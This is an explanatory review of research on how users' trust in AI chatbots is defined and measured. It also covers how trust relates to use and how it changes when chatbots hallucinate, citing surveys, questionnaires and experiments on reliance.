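# User trust in AI chatbots and how they handle hate speech, bias and hallucination

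## What does it mean to trust a chatbot, and how is trust measured?

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to compose answers. People use chatbots to look up facts, draft letters, write code and get advice on their health or marriages, and they can seldom tell from an answer alone whether it is sound. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods in fluent prose, treat groups of people unfairly or produce abuse. Their makers work to prevent this, but whether that work increases users' trust depends on the users as well as the software. Psychologists, computer scientists and pollsters have all studied this question, but they do not always mean the same thing by "trust", so the word needs defining first.

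### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and use

The usual starting definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that the other person will do something important, whether or not one can supervise them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Trust in this sense is the willingness to take a risk, rather than the act of taking it. It also differs from finding someone predictable, since a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees wouldn't trust him with it.

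Mayer and colleagues gave three grounds on which people judge whether someone is trustworthy. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a good analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wishing the trusting person well, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so someone who faithfully follows repugnant principles does not qualify. A perceived lack of any of the three can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most before they know much about the other party.

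This definition covers parties who seem to act of their own volition, and it is debatable whether a chatbot does. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with machines, avoids this problem by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. The review also adapts the three grounds for trust to machines, as performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose is relevant to chatbots because it brings in the company behind the product. Together, the two accounts give a workable definition of trust in a chatbot as a user's willingness to depend on it when a bad answer could do harm.

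Suppose a man with a cold asks a chatbot whether he can take a decongestant with his blood-pressure tablets. Asking is only use, since he can still ignore the answer. Trust is his willingness to act on the answer even though a wrong one could harm him. Reliance is behaviour, which in this case means taking the decongestant without calling a pharmacist. The chatbot's trustworthiness is how far it deserves his trust, which depends on things like how often it gets drug interactions right, not on his opinion of it.

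People can rely on a chatbot without trusting it. Someone may doubt its medical answer and follow it anyway because the pharmacy is shut. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. They rated the experts higher on knowledge and the AI higher on social grounds. So a rise in the number of people using chatbots is poor evidence of a rise in trust.

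Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust falls short of it. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See also ask how finely trust follows differences in capability, which they call resolution, and whether people trust particular functions or the system as a whole. A chatbot may be excellent at grammar but unreliable on local law, so the same level of trust in both would be wrong for at least one of them.

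Trust theory developed for autopilots and factory controls applies only partly to chatbots, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), because those machines have bounded tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to score. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust in chatbots tends to be higher, quicker to form and less calibrated than trust in industrial automation. It attributes this to familiar biases in which people mistake a knowledgeable manner for correctness, or let one good quality, such as fluency, influence their judgement of the others.

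### Made-up, biased and hateful answers

A hallucination is a plausible answer that is false or made up. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) cite an early case in which Bard, then Google's chatbot, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The first such picture dates from 2004, and the telescope did not launch until 2021. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that did not exist.

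A biased answer treats groups or political views unfairly, either openly or through its assumptions. For example, if a manager asks for references for two employees with identical records, the chatbot might praise the man's judgement and the woman's cheerfulness. The letters can be biased even if everything in them is true. A hateful answer attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, for instance by calling an ethnic minority vermin when someone asks why rents are rising.

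Researchers who study broken trust distinguish competence failures, which come from inability or error, from integrity failures, which come from dishonesty or bad values. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of social chatbots, takes this distinction from earlier work by Kim and colleagues. A hallucination usually looks like a competence failure, because the simplest explanation is that the chatbot could not supply the fact the user wanted. Bias and hate can look like integrity failures, because fairness is part of what people mean by integrity. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) lists fairness, honesty and transparency as principles of integrity. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) likewise groups "provides unbiased information" with "is honest", and keeps both separate from its items on expertise.

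However, users can see the same kind of answer as a failure of competence or of integrity. A user who knows something about how models learn may blame the lopsided references on poor training data, and so see a competence failure. A made-up citation can look like a lie if the chatbot insists that it has checked the source. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for people claiming benefits, counts worry about out-of-date rules as doubt about competence but treats links to official sources as a way to build trust in integrity. Such links also help users catch plain errors, however. Because integrity means keeping to principles that the *user* accepts, two people with opposed politics can disagree about whether the same answer on immigration is fair or partisan.

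The theory suggests why it should matter whether users doubt a chatbot's ability or its values. Ability is specific to a domain, so someone who catches a chatbot inventing a citation can reasonably still trust it with recipes. Doubt about its values is not so clearly limited to one domain. The theory therefore predicts that biased and hateful answers reduce trust more than false ones, but only experiments can show whether they do.

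### Asking people

Most studies measure trust by asking. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. A good example is the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, in which respondents rate a robot, an AI system or a person on a list of short descriptions. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) prints the 20 items of the second version:

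| Broad kind of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

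To develop the scale described in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) began with 62 words, which they expected to fall into two groups, capacity and personal trust. People's ratings suggested four groups instead. In a later study, 92 participants sorted 41 terms into as many piles as they liked, from two to six, and then named the piles. Almost three quarters made four or more, and the most common names ("competent", "dependable", "moral", "honest", "caring") matched the five subscales. Respondents may also mark an item "Does Not Fit", which is sensible because some may think that qualities like kindness don't apply to a program.

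When people rate a particular robot or person, though, the five subscales tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analysis typically yields only the two broad factors. People can evidently distinguish candour from kindness as concepts, but they tend to give a particular agent similar ratings on both. The two factors may be enough for chatbots, since the main question is whether a hateful answer lowers moral trust without lowering performance trust.

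The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, gives the second version of the questionnaire 3 out of 13 points (23%) on a checklist of good practice. The score is less damning than it looks because the checklist covers what the published paper reports, and much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation. Still, Malle and Ullman say that the measure needs further validation, meaning evidence that it consistently captures what it is supposed to capture.

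Researchers on trust in AI commonly write their own survey questions or adapt them from other fields. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues looked for validated scales before running a study of chatbot users and found few, as they report in *On a Scale of 1 to 5, How Reliable Are AI User Studies?* Measures of perceived fairness were worse. Of the 43 studies the team examined, 19 used a single question, and only one offered even a partial validation. The team then tested several questionnaires in a pilot with 122 Americans. The best available trust questionnaire, the 12-item Human-Computer Trust Scale, gave consistent answers, but its items fell into three groups, while its designers had reported four. A scale of AI literacy did so badly that the team dropped it. The pilot is too small to discredit an established scale, but it is reason enough not to assume that published scales are reliable.

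Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test of the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automation in general. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust, which its designers treated as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski's team showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car behaving well or badly. The bad chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though one common measure of fit still fell outside its recommended limit.

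Used that way, the questionnaire produced very different scores for the accurate and inaccurate chatbots. On a seven-point scale, mean trust was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one, while mean distrust was 2.31 and 4.81, respectively. The errors were crude, so these results reveal little about how people respond to subtle ones. Measuring trust and distrust separately is still useful, because a user may trust a chatbot's facts but be wary of its maker's motives, and a study that combines the two into one score will report lukewarm trust.

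### Watching what they do

Researchers can instead observe behaviour. In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again, and the researcher counts how often the participant switches. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments of this general kind, 20 of which collected answers both before and after the advice. They conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, meaning that they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study which measures only reliance has not measured trust.

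Two rates describe the errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and a user deals with them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

Over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

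Of the chatbot's 100 answers, 20 are wrong, and this user accepts 15 of them. Most of the 13 answers she rejects are correct. Lee and See would call this poor resolution. She still looks reasonably careful overall, because her acceptance rate of 87% is not far from the chatbot's accuracy of 80%. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have judged 80 correctly, compared with her 77, but would also have accepted all 20 errors. Which of them did better depends on how harmful it is to accept an error compared with rejecting a correct answer.

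Published rates depend on which cases a study counts. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because two parties who agree may have made the same mistake. If the user above already held the chatbot's view on 9 of the 15 errors she accepted, she switched to a wrong answer in 6 of the 11 cases that count, and her over-reliance rate drops from 75% to 55% with no change in her behaviour. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI helpers, uses a different base. Its teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These figures are not comparable with the 75%, but they show that people can also err by trusting the AI too little.

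Srinivasan and Thomason also show how trust and reliance are connected. Doctors diagnosed a series of 30 cases with a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time, and after each case they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, against 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. Trust ratings therefore predicted behaviour in this study, but a high rating doesn't show whether the behaviour was appropriate, because when doctors trusted the AI more, they rejected fewer of its correct diagnoses but also accepted more of its wrong ones. Unlike these doctors, chatbot users rarely learn the correct answer straight afterwards.

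These measures are also harder to apply to conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, that its influence builds up over many turns, and that a user can adopt an argument while rejecting its conclusion. Personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer to score against, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes. Ibrahim's team therefore suggests measures such as how much of the chatbot's text remains in a user's final draft, whether users reach their goals, and how often they open the sources or catch errors planted by researchers. Checking gives some evidence of trust, but a user who never opens a source may either trust the chatbot completely or not care much about the answer.

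A benchmark of "trustworthy AI" puts questions to a model and scores the replies for truth, bias or harmful content. It measures how trustworthy the model is on those questions, not how much users trust it. Users may not be able to apply the score either. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what 85% on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, could mean to an ordinary person. Most people have to rely on perceived safety, their own belief about how likely a chatbot is to give harmful, unfair or false answers. Opinion surveys record this belief.

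## Do people who think chatbots are unsafe trust them less and use them less?

People who expect chatbots to give false or unfair answers trust them less and, on average, use them less often. But perceived safety predicts trust much better than it predicts use. Many people who doubt chatbots use them every week, and most people who trust chatbots for news don't get their news from them.

### What people say when pollsters ask

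*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, ran in February 2026. In it, 49% said they use chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults use one daily. In August 2024, when the question was whether people had ever used a chatbot, 33% said they had. That question also counted people who had tried one once and given up, so the comparison probably understates the growth in use.

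Pew then asked the 2,502 people who don't use chatbots how far each of five reasons explained it:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
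| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Non-users who call inaccuracy a major reason for not using chatbots make up about 23% of all US adults. They would not necessarily all start using chatbots if the answers improved, because respondents could give several reasons, and someone with no interest in chatbots can easily agree that they don't trust them either. Pew asked only non-users about accuracy, so their doubts can't be compared with those of users. None of the five reasons mentioned biased or hateful answers, so the survey doesn't measure how many people avoid chatbots because of such answers.

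Users also have doubts about accuracy, but many still get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports on an August 2026 Pew survey in which 35% of US adults got news from chatbots at least rarely, up from 25% a year earlier. Of these users, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This figure measures perceived errors, since people overlook some false statements and wrongly dispute some true ones. It also leaves out anyone who gave up on chatbot news after a bad experience, because they now say they never get news this way.

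Such figures depend heavily on how the question is asked. In February, 13% of adults said yes when Pew asked whether they use chatbots to get news. In August, when they could answer "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", 15% chose one of the first two and another 20% chose "rarely". Many occasional users probably think of themselves as non-users when the only choices are yes and no.

The best source for directly comparing users' and non-users' trust is the Digital News Report 2026 from the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. The University of Oxford says the report draws on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, including 44% of users and 17% of non-users. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year.

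These percentages also show how often people who trust chatbot news use it. Suppose that the "users" are the 10% who get news from chatbots in a given week. A typical 1,000 respondents would then divide as follows:

| | Trust chatbot news | Don't say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Don't use them for news | 153 | 747 | 900 |
| Total | 197 | 803 | 1,000 |

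The total of 197 people who trust chatbot news agrees with the published 20%, so the assumption looks sound. Of those people, 44 ÷ 197 = 22% use it, about three times the rate among everyone else (56 ÷ 803 = 7%). But more than half of users don't say they trust it, and almost four in five of those who trust it don't use it.

The Reuters Institute also found that more people use chatbot news in countries where more people trust it. A country's level of trust predicts its level of use considerably better for chatbots than for social media. The chapter's explanation is that people have to decide to ask a chatbot about an election, and are unlikely to do so if they expect a bad answer, whereas on social media they see news while looking for something else, whether they trust it or not.

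A second survey from the same institute found much higher levels of trust. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *AI is becoming an information gateway*, a summary by the report's co-author (Simon, 2026), 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. The figures were 76% for advice and 72% for news, the latter far above the 44% in the Digital News Report. The two surveys cover different countries and also measure trust in different things. People may well trust the answers they got themselves more than they trust chatbot news in general.

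The broadest international survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, which researchers at the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) used representative online panels in each country between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, surveying over 48,000 people in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption* (Knowles, 2025) reports that 66% used AI regularly. At least 20% of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. The study is nearly two years old and covers AI of every kind, so it is weaker evidence about today's chatbots than the two Reuters Institute surveys.

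### Measuring perceived safety

Unlike these surveys, *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely people think a chatbot is to insult someone or repeat a stereotype. In December 2024, the researchers recruited 123 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nearly all had used a chatbot in the previous three months. Participants rated how likely a chatbot is to produce each of 13 kinds of bad output, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and also answered questions about trust and fairness.

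Risk ratings fell into three groups. Participants thought false or unhelpful answers were the most likely (mean 2.86), followed by discriminatory answers (2.16) and offensive language (1.69). Fairness ratings fell into two groups, politeness (3.88) and a broader mix of accuracy, ethics and even-handedness (3.40). Trust in the chatbot's reliability averaged 2.92, close to the middle of the scale.

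People who saw more risk trusted chatbots less. The correlation between trust in chatbots' reliability and perceived risk was −0.63 for false or unhelpful answers, −0.44 for discriminatory answers and −0.29 for offensive language. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

Almost everyone in the sample thought offensive language unlikely, and a belief that people share can't explain much of the difference in their trust. Users may still care about hateful answers. The group of questions about false answers also includes two about bias, on whether chatbots are less helpful in some languages or to some social groups. The researchers dropped the question closest to hate speech because it didn't fit neatly into any one group. It was about output that is hateful towards people because of their race, religion or another characteristic. The remaining questions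 about offensive language were mostly about swearing, insults and threats.

Tolsdorf and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts people by the overall pattern of their answers. It produced three kinds of user:

| Mean rating, from 1 to 5 | Hesitant Skeptics (37 people) | Cautious Trusters (42) | Confident Adopters (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of false or unhelpful answers | 3.80 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
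| Risk of discriminatory answers | 3.15 | 2.06 | 1.43 |
| Risk of offensive language | 2.29 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Trust in reliability | 2.24 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Fairness, apart from politeness | 2.68 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| Use a chatbot more than once a week | 41% | 62% | 75% |

The Cautious Trusters see clearly more risk than the Confident Adopters, yet they trust chatbots just as much and think them just as fair. Trust is markedly lower only among people who consider false answers likely. If that pattern is real, chatbot makers would gain little trust by reducing a perceived risk that is already small, but could gain a good deal by reassuring the most worried users.

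The small sample is one reason to treat these results with caution, but there are others. The researchers formed the groups from the same ratings that the table compares, so we would expect the groups to differ on them. Some measures of statistical fit favoured five groups, but the researchers chose three, partly because three were easier to interpret. The difference in frequency of use is more informative, because the groups weren't based on it.

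The researchers also found that 35% of the Hesitant Skeptics were not heterosexual, about twice the share in either of the other groups. People who have more reason to expect prejudice may be quicker to expect it from a chatbot. However, that 35% is only 13 people, and non-White participants were, if anything, more likely to be Confident Adopters.

For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of whom studied computer science, and interviewed four of them. The students rated ChatGPT on seven qualities, including expertise, ease of use and how ethically it behaves. Expertise was the best predictor of overall trust, and ethical behaviour was the only other quality with a statistically reliable effect. Among students who gave equal ratings on the other six qualities, each extra point for expertise went with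 0.34 more points of trust, and each extra point for ethical behaviour with 0.19. So perceived safety predicted trust among these students, even when they thought ChatGPT was equally capable.

The students' answers about citations are harder to interpret. They trusted ChatGPT less for finding sources than for any of the other ten tasks, with a mean of 2.19 out of 5, against 3.05 for summarising. Yet students who trusted it more to find sources also tended to trust it more overall. This correlation, 0.31, was the highest for any task, while the one for summarising was about zero. Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that some students mistake confident output for accurate output. They may be right, but a correlation can't show it. A simpler possibility is that students who have caught ChatGPT inventing references trust it less both for sources and overall. One interviewee, a postgraduate they call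 Ishaan, looked up the references, found that they didn't exist, and stopped trusting ChatGPT with complex work. The correlation is also weak, and with only 115 students, chance could easily explain why it was higher than the next highest, 0.24 for problem-solving.

### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

Three things could explain why users trust chatbots more than non-users do. Trust may lead to use, as when someone opens ChatGPT because she expects a good answer. Use may build trust, as when months of sound answers convince a doubter. Or the groups may differ because people who like new technology are readier both to try chatbots and to believe them, while people who dislike the answers stop using them. The remaining users would then look trusting even if using a chatbot had never changed anyone's mind. If trust leads to use, convincing doubters that chatbots are safe should bring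 in new users. If use builds trust, doubters need to try a chatbot first. If the two groups simply contain different sorts of people, neither reassuring doubters nor getting them to try a chatbot will achieve much.

The non-users in Gottfried and colleagues' survey provide the most direct evidence that trust affects use, because many of them name distrust as a reason for staying away, although people are not always good at explaining why they don't do something. All three explanations predict the Digital News Report's gap between 44% and 17%. Its users and non-users also differ in age and interest in news, since chatbot news is more popular with the youngest respondents than the oldest (17% against 5%) and with the keenest followers of news. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because a country's age structure or attitude to technology could raise both trust and use.

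Simon's figures for trust among people who use AI for a particular purpose are especially vulnerable to self-selection. Anyone who tried asking a chatbot for news, disliked the result and stopped would no longer be counted. The headline figures from Gillespie's team are even weaker evidence about cause, because they are separate totals for trust and use.

In one of the two smaller studies, Tolsdorf and colleagues found that frequent users were more likely to be Confident Adopters even after accounting for age, education, income, ethnicity, gender, disability and sexual orientation. Those characteristics therefore don't fully explain the link, though temperament or type of work might. In the other, Edinburgh students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5, against 2.85 for the others. Bouyzourn and Birch acknowledge that trust and use may each increase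 the other. Their interviews suggest that experience can raise or lower trust. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, came to trust ChatGPT more after checking its answers and finding them accurate or nearly so, while Ishaan came to trust it less after checking its references. In the survey, students who said they understood how language models work also trusted ChatGPT less than those who didn't.

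To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they first used a chatbot, or give access to some people at random and compare them with the rest. Pew could in principle follow the same people, because its respondents belong to a standing panel, but its published trends compare only the totals from one survey to the next.

### How use grows while distrust stays high

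The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI systems such as ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 across six countries, and Simon puts it at 51% in 2026. Confidence has not risen with use in the United States, where 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both August 2024 and February 2026.

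Many people use AI despite having doubts about it. At least a fifth of the respondents in the Melbourne study used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, and 41% of the Hesitant Skeptics used a chatbot more than once a week. Separate totals for use and distrust don't show how many people do both, because the users and the doubters may be mostly different people. With 49% of Americans using chatbots and 59% lacking confidence in the companies, the overlap could be as small as 8%.

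Young Americans show a milder form of the same combination. Two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, but the younger group is also the most likely of any age group to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 35% of the oldest group). These findings are compatible, because a student can worry about what AI will do to jobs over the next 20 years and still believe what ChatGPT tells her about photosynthesis.

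The main reason people gave for using AI in the nine-country survey was that it provides faster and easier answers (64%), while 21% said they get more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Simon concludes that trust does not, at this stage, seem central to why people rely on these systems. This goes a little too far, because people who use AI for convenience might still stop if they didn't trust it, and three quarters of those who asked it factual questions did trust the answers.

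Low stakes also help explain why people use chatbots they don't trust. Tom wouldn't use ChatGPT for anything important, but he is happy to let it debug his code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". If it's wrong, he loses a minute and finds out at once. Someone can use a chatbot all day for jobs like this with hardly any trust, if trust means being willing to risk harm. Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, though, since 42% of American chatbot users say they ask for medical advice.

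Some people who use chatbots for news also check what they read. The Reuters Institute found that when they click through to the original source, they are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the story or learn more about who published it. Checking lets people use a chatbot even if they doubt its answers. But a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, which suggests they have at least some trust in the chatbot.

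Habit probably plays a part, but there is little evidence for it. Among people who use chatbots for news, 24% say chatbots are the first place they go for most things. That could reflect habit or a considered preference, and these surveys didn't measure which.

Finally, people increasingly see AI answers without choosing to. Search engines such as Google now place AI summaries above their results, and 60% of American adults say they read them. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read AI summaries but say they never use a chatbot. Across the nine countries, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in search during the previous week. Someone who avoids ChatGPT because he thinks it makes things up may still read an AI summary when he looks up a symptom. If the Reuters Institute is right that trust predicts use because asking a chatbot is a deliberate choice, that link should weaken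 as more people get AI answers from ordinary searches.

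## What happens to trust when a chatbot makes things up?

Most people keep using a chatbot after catching it making things up, but many become choosier about what they trust it with. Ishaan, for example, stopped relying on ChatGPT for complex work. It is less clear whether people become careful about the right things, because they seem to go mainly by how serious a mistake would be for them, which is a poor guide to how likely a mistake is.

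### How many users lose trust

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, almost all in Germany or Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a chatbot, 49% said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

The 49% is hard to interpret, because unchanged trust isn't necessarily high trust. One respondent had been very sceptical from the start and so had little trust to lose. Others had no hallucination to react to. Only 68% said they had met one, while 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. Among those who had met one, the share whose trust was unchanged could be anywhere from 25% (17 out of 68), if everyone in the other two groups reported unchanged trust, to 72% (49 out of 68), if nobody in them did.

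The survey itself also caused some of the loss of trust it recorded. It showed respondents an example of a hallucination, which shook a few who hadn't known that chatbots make things up. One, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." Others said their trust had declined more slowly, over months of use.

The respondents in Ryser and colleagues' study look careful. They came through university channels, LinkedIn and email, and 38% said they always verify what a chatbot tells them. In a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY, which the paper cites, only 27% of Germans said they verify AI content. Ryser and colleagues argue that their sample is large and varied enough to represent people of similar background, but a large sample doesn't do much to correct the results if careful people are more likely to answer.

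YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that, among Britons who look up facts with AI, 21% of those who notice hallucinations very or fairly often rated their trust in chatbots at least 6 out of 10, against 35% of those who rarely or never notice them. People who look up facts with AI every day notice hallucinations more often but also trust chatbots more. A third of them notice hallucinations often, compared with 23% of all fact-finders, and 43% rated their trust at 6 or higher. This hides part of the link between errors and distrust, so the gap is probably wider than 14 points among people who use chatbots equally often. Distrust may also explain some of the gap, since people who distrust a chatbot have more reason to look for its mistakes.

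People who lose trust in a chatbot don't always stop using it. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had received misleading answers from ChatGPT. Afterwards, 54.1% kept using it as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% decided to stop. The last figure is probably too low, because the researchers recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and so missed anyone who had quit over misleading answers before then.

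"Banal deception" means that a user ends up with a false belief without the machine intending to deceive anyone. It covers much more than hallucination. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (47%), while 40% of participants reported factual inaccuracies and only 16% had encountered fabricated stories. Many of the people who carried on as before may have been forgiving something fairly minor.

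### Noticing the error

A false answer reduces a user's trust in a chatbot only if the user finds out that it is false. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest test of chatbots' answers about news, gives some idea of how many chances users have had to find out. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC led the work, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it.

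According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The figure was 76% for Gemini and between 30% and 37% for the other three assistants. These problems included missing or misleading attributions, which affected 31% of answers, so the 45% doesn't measure hallucination alone. The 20% of answers with major inaccuracies is a closer measure, though it includes outdated information as well as invented details. Ponsford (2025) gives an example of invention in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. When the journalists asked whether Turkey is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about a nonexistent EU policy.

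The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they aren't neutral judges. Their test is also old for this technology, because the journalists evaluated the answers in May and June 2025. The chatbots were already improving. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems on questions about BBC news fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in this one. The problem persisted in August 2026, when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles about it.

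If one news answer in five contains a major inaccuracy, a user who asks ten questions about the news has roughly a 90% chance of getting at least one such answer. Yet 17% of Britons who use AI to look up facts told YouGov they had never noticed a chatbot being wrong. Some of them may ask easier questions, but others must have missed errors.

One reason is that many users don't look at the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey for a British publishers' association, in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer. Publishers have an interest in this finding because they lose money when readers don't click. Users can also check an answer by searching elsewhere. Still, the 26% figure contrasts with the 89% of Ryser and colleagues' respondents who said they always or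 sometimes verify answers.

Some errors are also easier to spot than others. In that survey, 58% of respondents who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them by their poor content. A well-written hallucination may lack this sign. Most of the 12 people Zhan and colleagues interviewed found partly correct answers the hardest to judge. One, a marketing manager, had asked ChatGPT for leading thinkers in her industry and received a list that mixed real people with invented ones. Another, a solicitor, said he would take the response "as the truth" on unfamiliar subjects.

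### Judging how bad it was

Once users know about an error, they have to decide how much it matters. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) tested this in two experiments at the University of Málaga, reported in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*. They asked 1,004 students to imagine planning three days in Barcelona with ChatGPT's help, and showed them all screenshots of its suggestions. About half also read that the recommended restaurant didn't exist, that a concert hall was farther from the park than ChatGPT had suggested, and that the walking route was a bad idea, so they didn't have to notice the errors themselves.

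Students who knew about the errors rated ChatGPT's accuracy at 3.93 out of 7, against 4.53 for the others. They also trusted it less, and students who trusted it less were less willing to follow the itinerary. To see how the errors might affect willingness, the researchers fitted a statistical model that divides the effect into routes. Multiplying the strengths of the links along a route gives the effect of that route:

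| Route from the errors to willingness | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Errors → less trust → less willing | −0.279 × 0.704 | −0.196 |
| Errors → seems less accurate → seems less useful → less trust → less willing | −0.150 × 0.672 × 0.241 × 0.704 | −0.017 |

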